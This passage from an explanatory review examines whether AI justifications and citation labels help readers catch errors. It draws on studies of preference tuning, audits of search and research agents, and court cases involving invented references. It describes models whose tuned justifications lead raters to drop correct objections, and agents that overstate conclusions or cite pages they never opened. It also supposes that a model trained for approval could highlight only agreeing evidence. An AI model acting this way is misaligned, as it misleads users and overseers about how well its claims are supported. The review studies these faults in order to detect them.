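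In their detailed figures, the balanced score rose between the base model and the final release in all eight comparisons (two models on four sets of questions), mostly because raters recognised more of the right answers. However, of the wrong answers that raters had rejected before seeing any justification, the share they still rejected after reading it fell in all eight comparisons. The preference-tuning stage by itself also lowered this share in all eight. Results were mixed for wrong answers that raters had at first accepted. Overall, post-training made the justifications more useful for confirming right answers, but also made raters more likely to drop a correct objection after reading them.

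Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference tuning makes the justifications of wrong answers more fluent and so removes the cues that reveal errors. But training also corrects the easy mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to spot however the model describes them. Separating these explanations would require comparing justifications for the same wrong answers before and after training.

The same question arises in comparisons between models of different sizes. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time. When it was wrong, its working led raters to reject only 26% of the answers they had already rejected and 7% of those they had accepted. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which was right 78% of the time, these figures were 76% and 60%. But with 200 questions, DeepSeek-V3 made only about eight errors, and some of those may be mistakes in the answer key.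 On competition problems, however, the large Llama 4 Maverick had the highest balanced score of the seven models, as well as an accuracy of 90%. Larger models' errors are therefore not always harder to see, but developers can't rely on a more capable model's working to make its errors visible.

### What made errors easier to see

Changing only the style of a justification didn't reliably help. The researchers had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in a more formal style or in fewer words. On school mathematics, all three versions lowered the balanced score for every model, by 0.015 to 0.080. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain usually raised the score by less than 0.02, and hedging every answer often worked about as well. The models' confidence poorly predicted which of their answers were wrong.

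Two methods did better, and both add information that the original justification lacked. The first, for mathematics, gives a model several alternative answers to the same question. The model notes where they differ and rewrites the justification to show the doubtful steps, keeping the final answer. This raised the balanced score in all six comparisons, by 0.024 to 0.083, mostly by helping raters catch wrong answers. It didn't work consistently on factual questions, and for one model it lowered the score by 0.069. Several answers may contain the same false fact, and when they differ, the model may be unable to tell which is right.

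The second method, for factual questions, is close to a check label. One model splits the justification into claims. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges each claim correct, incorrect or not verifiable, and the first model adds a visible note after each claim judged incorrect or not verifiable. The balanced score rose in all six comparisons, by 0.026 to 0.086. In the best case, raters reading the justification with notes caught 51% of the wrong answers they would have accepted from the answer alone, compared with 29% without notes.

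These gains are modest, given that the notes mark which claims are false. The raters were language models, so the effect on people is unknown. The "not verifiable" note covers both matters of opinion and facts that need more context, but a check label should distinguish between them.

### Features of a label that these results favour

The second method and the red marks in the online-shop experiment both show the reader the result of a check, whereas the proposed check label only names one. The evidence for showing results is stronger, so software should run the quick checks, such as matching a quotation or recalculating a percentage, and display the results next to the claim. Labels that only name a check would then be reserved for claims that need a person's time or judgement. The display must make clear which checks have been run. If a reader mistakes a named check for a completed one,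 the label could reassure them as the highlights on wrong answers did.

The browser studies suggest that a label should open the source at the right place. A reader given a link to a 60-page set of minutes still has to do most of the searching, whereas a link to the relevant item, highlighted on the page, makes the check almost immediate. If the search took several steps, the linked page should also keep the search filters. In one of the web-agent tasks, the agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and a reader could see the mistake in the search box. If an agent answers from memory, it has no pages to show, so the reader knows at once that the answer still needs checking.

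None of the studies tested the third field of a label, the result that would refute the claim. The panel of steps comes closest, because it can show a claimed 10% next to a calculated 67.3%. A label could do the same for the council vote by showing the claimed date next to the date in the minutes. The evidence should include anything that counts against the claim, and the reader should be able to ask for more, as in the ranking study.

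Making readers commit to a verdict before they see the label might also help. But Zhu and colleagues note that earlier attempts to make people think harder about AI advice reduced over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate, since people accepted less of the good advice as well as the bad.

Careful reading also takes time, and reading the label still has to take less time than finding a check unaided. None of these studies measured those two times separately.

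No study here tests labels written by a model trained to win readers' approval, which is the largest gap in this evidence. Models prompted for the task wrote the highlights and ranked the evidence, a separate model picked out the web agent's pages, and researchers planted the errors about the online shop. None of these systems had learned from readers' decisions. A model rewarded whenever a reader accepts its answer could learn to highlight the passage that agrees with it and leave out the one that doesn't. People voted for answers with irrelevant citations, which suggests that misleading labels could win their approval too. The ten-point gain in catching wrong responses with the browser extension is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast. A direct test would compare how many of the same wrong answers people catch with labels written before and after this kind of training.

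## Records of deployed systems

Developers already attach citations to AI answers on a vast scale. Google, for example, puts an AI Overview (a generated summary with links) above its ordinary search results. Records of these products show how often the citations are wrong and what happens when nobody checks them. They rarely show why a model erred, because finding the cause requires experiments on training. They also can't show how a model would behave if it were trained to name the check that could refute each claim.

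### Links that lead nowhere

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, making 1,600 queries. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and link. According to Futurism, more than 60% of the answers were wrong, and error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* reports that more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken links.

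The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, since the researchers chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. Some of the publishers block AI companies' software from reading their sites, which may explain some failures. But tools that couldn't find an article could have declined to answer, which they were generally bad at doing. Tracing a quotation is an unusual request, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often the tools' everyday answers were wrong. The models are also now obsolete.

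Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten models and agents, mostly from 2025, gave in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5 to 18% of the links did not load. Between 3 and 13% of all links neither loaded nor had a saved copy in the Internet Archive, so those pages probably never existed, though the archive misses some real pages. Citing more sources didn't make each citation more reliable. The worst system, a research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave about 113 links per question, of which about 15 were probably invented.

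### Real sources that do not support the claim

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested this with three open models that answered biomedical research questions. A judge model found that, of 4,649 citations to real papers or trial records, 37% supported the claim, 47% supported part of it and 16% did not support it. A second judge put the unsupported share at 11%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the body of a paper.

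For *Does the Citation Matter?*, the newest large audit of a search product, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and received an AI Overview for 96% of them. They used a small model to check whether the cited pages supported each cited statement. After correcting for the model's mistakes, using 100 statements checked by hand, they estimated that the pages supported about 57% of the cited statements (95% interval 45 to 69%). Factual claims with no citation made up 21% of all statements. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

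That rate does not necessarily apply to all searches. Agnoli and colleagues mention an audit by Xu and colleagues that found only 11% of claims unsupported, but that audit used simpler, non-medical questions and a different judge. The health questions came from a test of medical chatbots and averaged 44 words, much longer than a typical search.

Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that 17 to 33% of answers from legal research tools were flawed (recounted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026), even though these tools search a library of real cases before they answer. They counted an answer as flawed if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it.

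The most capable research agents have a subtler version of this problem. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the main conclusions of reports by seven systems. For each conclusion, one model searched all the cited documents for support, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge then decided whether the conclusion was stronger than the combined evidence. One report claimed that a method for training models without pooling private data "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data, but the sources showed only that the method can reduce it.

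This audit comes closer to a refuting check than the others because it looks for evidence against each claim. Across four sets of questions, the judge found material overstatement in 23 to 32% of conclusions from two GPT-5.6 models, 45 to 54% of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because in a sample of 73 claims, a human reviewer agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement.

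One cause seems to be that agents don't read what they cite. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The researchers then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. Overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. The documents or the instructions alone helped much less. A developer could therefore require a model to open any record it names in a check label, and confirm this in its action log.

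### Sources that are wrong or out of date

A citation can match its source exactly and still mislead if the source is wrong. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several AI models about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after the charity wrote about the claims. A search after publication could have found a refutation, so a label naming a fact-checker's archive might have exposed the error. The charity chose claims that were already misleading people, so its test doesn't show how often ordinary answers contain misinformation.

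Other sources may have been written by a language model. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Detection software classed about 16% of the sources the chatbots cited as AI-generated. An AI-generated source may be accurate, but it is a weak check on a model that may make the same errors.

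In law, a source can also lose its authority. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that a court has since set aside. A reader who opened the case would miss the error, because the decision would still say what the model claimed. The label would need to name a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision.

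A citation is weak evidence that an answer is right. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against criteria written by doctors. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete, and those that cited nothing scored about the same as the rest. The model may have post-rationalized its citations, or the cited pages may have been poor, and the audit's results fit both explanations. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a similar mismatch in news chatbots. GPT-5 cited sources more often than Gemini 3 Pro (97.8% of answers versus 84.7%) but was right less often (85.0% versus 93.7%).

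### How often readers open a source

Very few readers would notice any of these faults. Pew Research Center collected the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in 1% of visits to pages with an overview, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

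A typical health overview in the September 2026 audit cited about eight sources. If clicks were spread evenly over that many sources, a reader would open any one of them about once in 800 visits. Many searches are too trivial to need checking, and some people may check in other ways, such as running a second search. But a developer can't count on ordinary readers to discover bad labels, and a reader who finds one may never report it.

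### Invented references in courts and published reports

Court decisions record what happens when nobody checks a reference. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned these, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Looking up the decisions in an independent database would have exposed the error, but asking ChatGPT for their text could not, because it can produce a text whether or not the case exists. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

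The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

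New cases in Charlotin's database seem to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. But the real fall may be smaller, because the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. The 2026 figures, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, total 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. That is over 200 more than the whole database held in December 2025, so Charlotin has evidently kept finding older decisions.

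We can't tell from these counts how often an AI-written brief contains an invented case. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports about one documented example for every 41,000 American court cases since the start of 2023. But that ratio includes cases in which nobody used AI and omits errors that nobody caught.

Errors are more likely to be found in court than elsewhere because an opponent has a reason to look for them. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which the opposing lawyer found that six cases cited in the opening brief did not exist. The defendant called them citation or formatting errors, then cited more nonexistent cases, for a total of 23. An opposing model would look for errors in check labels in the same way.

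In *A major KPMG report on AI* (June 2026), Hale reported that a publication by the accounting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations, and that GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, was warning of a rise in invented citations.

Some people who file invented references believe the references have already been checked. In one American case, lawyers for the insurer State Farm filed documents citing nonexistent cases. The lawyer who had used the AI tool wrongly thought that it was connected to the legal database Westlaw and that it checked its own citations, according to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. A reader who assumed that the check named in a label had already been done would make a similar mistake.

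People can also get imaginary citations from AI without consulting a chatbot. A senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search.

### Checking labels before a reader sees them

Most of these invented references would have been easy to detect. The non-profit Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free software that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. Rao and colleagues wrote a link checker in 83 lines of code. When three models used it to correct their own answers, the share of links that didn't load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By another count in the same paper,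 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were still probably invented. A smaller model ran the checker but kept proposing flagged links, so separate software, not the model, should block bad links.

The table, which extends one that Hicks made for legal work, shows which faults software could catch before anyone reads a label.

| Fault in the label | What would find it | Could software do it first? |
|---|---|---|
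| The link or record doesn't exist | Open the link, or look the record up in a catalogue | Yes, if the site allows it and the catalogue is complete |
| The quotation isn't in the source | Compare the two texts | Yes, if the text is available |
| The source is no longer valid | Look for later corrections or rulings | Only where somebody keeps track of them |
| The source doesn't support the claim | Read the source | Partly, with a judge model that makes mistakes |
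| The check would pass even if the claim were false | Work out what result a false claim would give | Sometimes, by testing altered claims |

The link checker used for the first row could not classify 10 to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were either live or blocked but accessible. Software should therefore mark a label "not checked" instead of rejecting it when the checker cannot classify its link.

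Automatic checks would also make it easier to deter a model from inventing references. If software examines every label in training and nearly always spots an invented one, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than what the model gains by inventing it. But the model can still gain by citing a real source that doesn't support its claim. Rao and colleagues' tool would accept any live page as a replacement for a dead link, even an irrelevant one. Replacing the link also removes a sign that the model may have had no source for the claim. When a label fails, the software should therefore send the claim itself for checking.

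Courts may already be seeing a shift towards errors that are harder to detect. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A Delaware lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in place (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). The edited brief would pass a program that compares quotations with their sources, and only someone who read the cases would find the errors.
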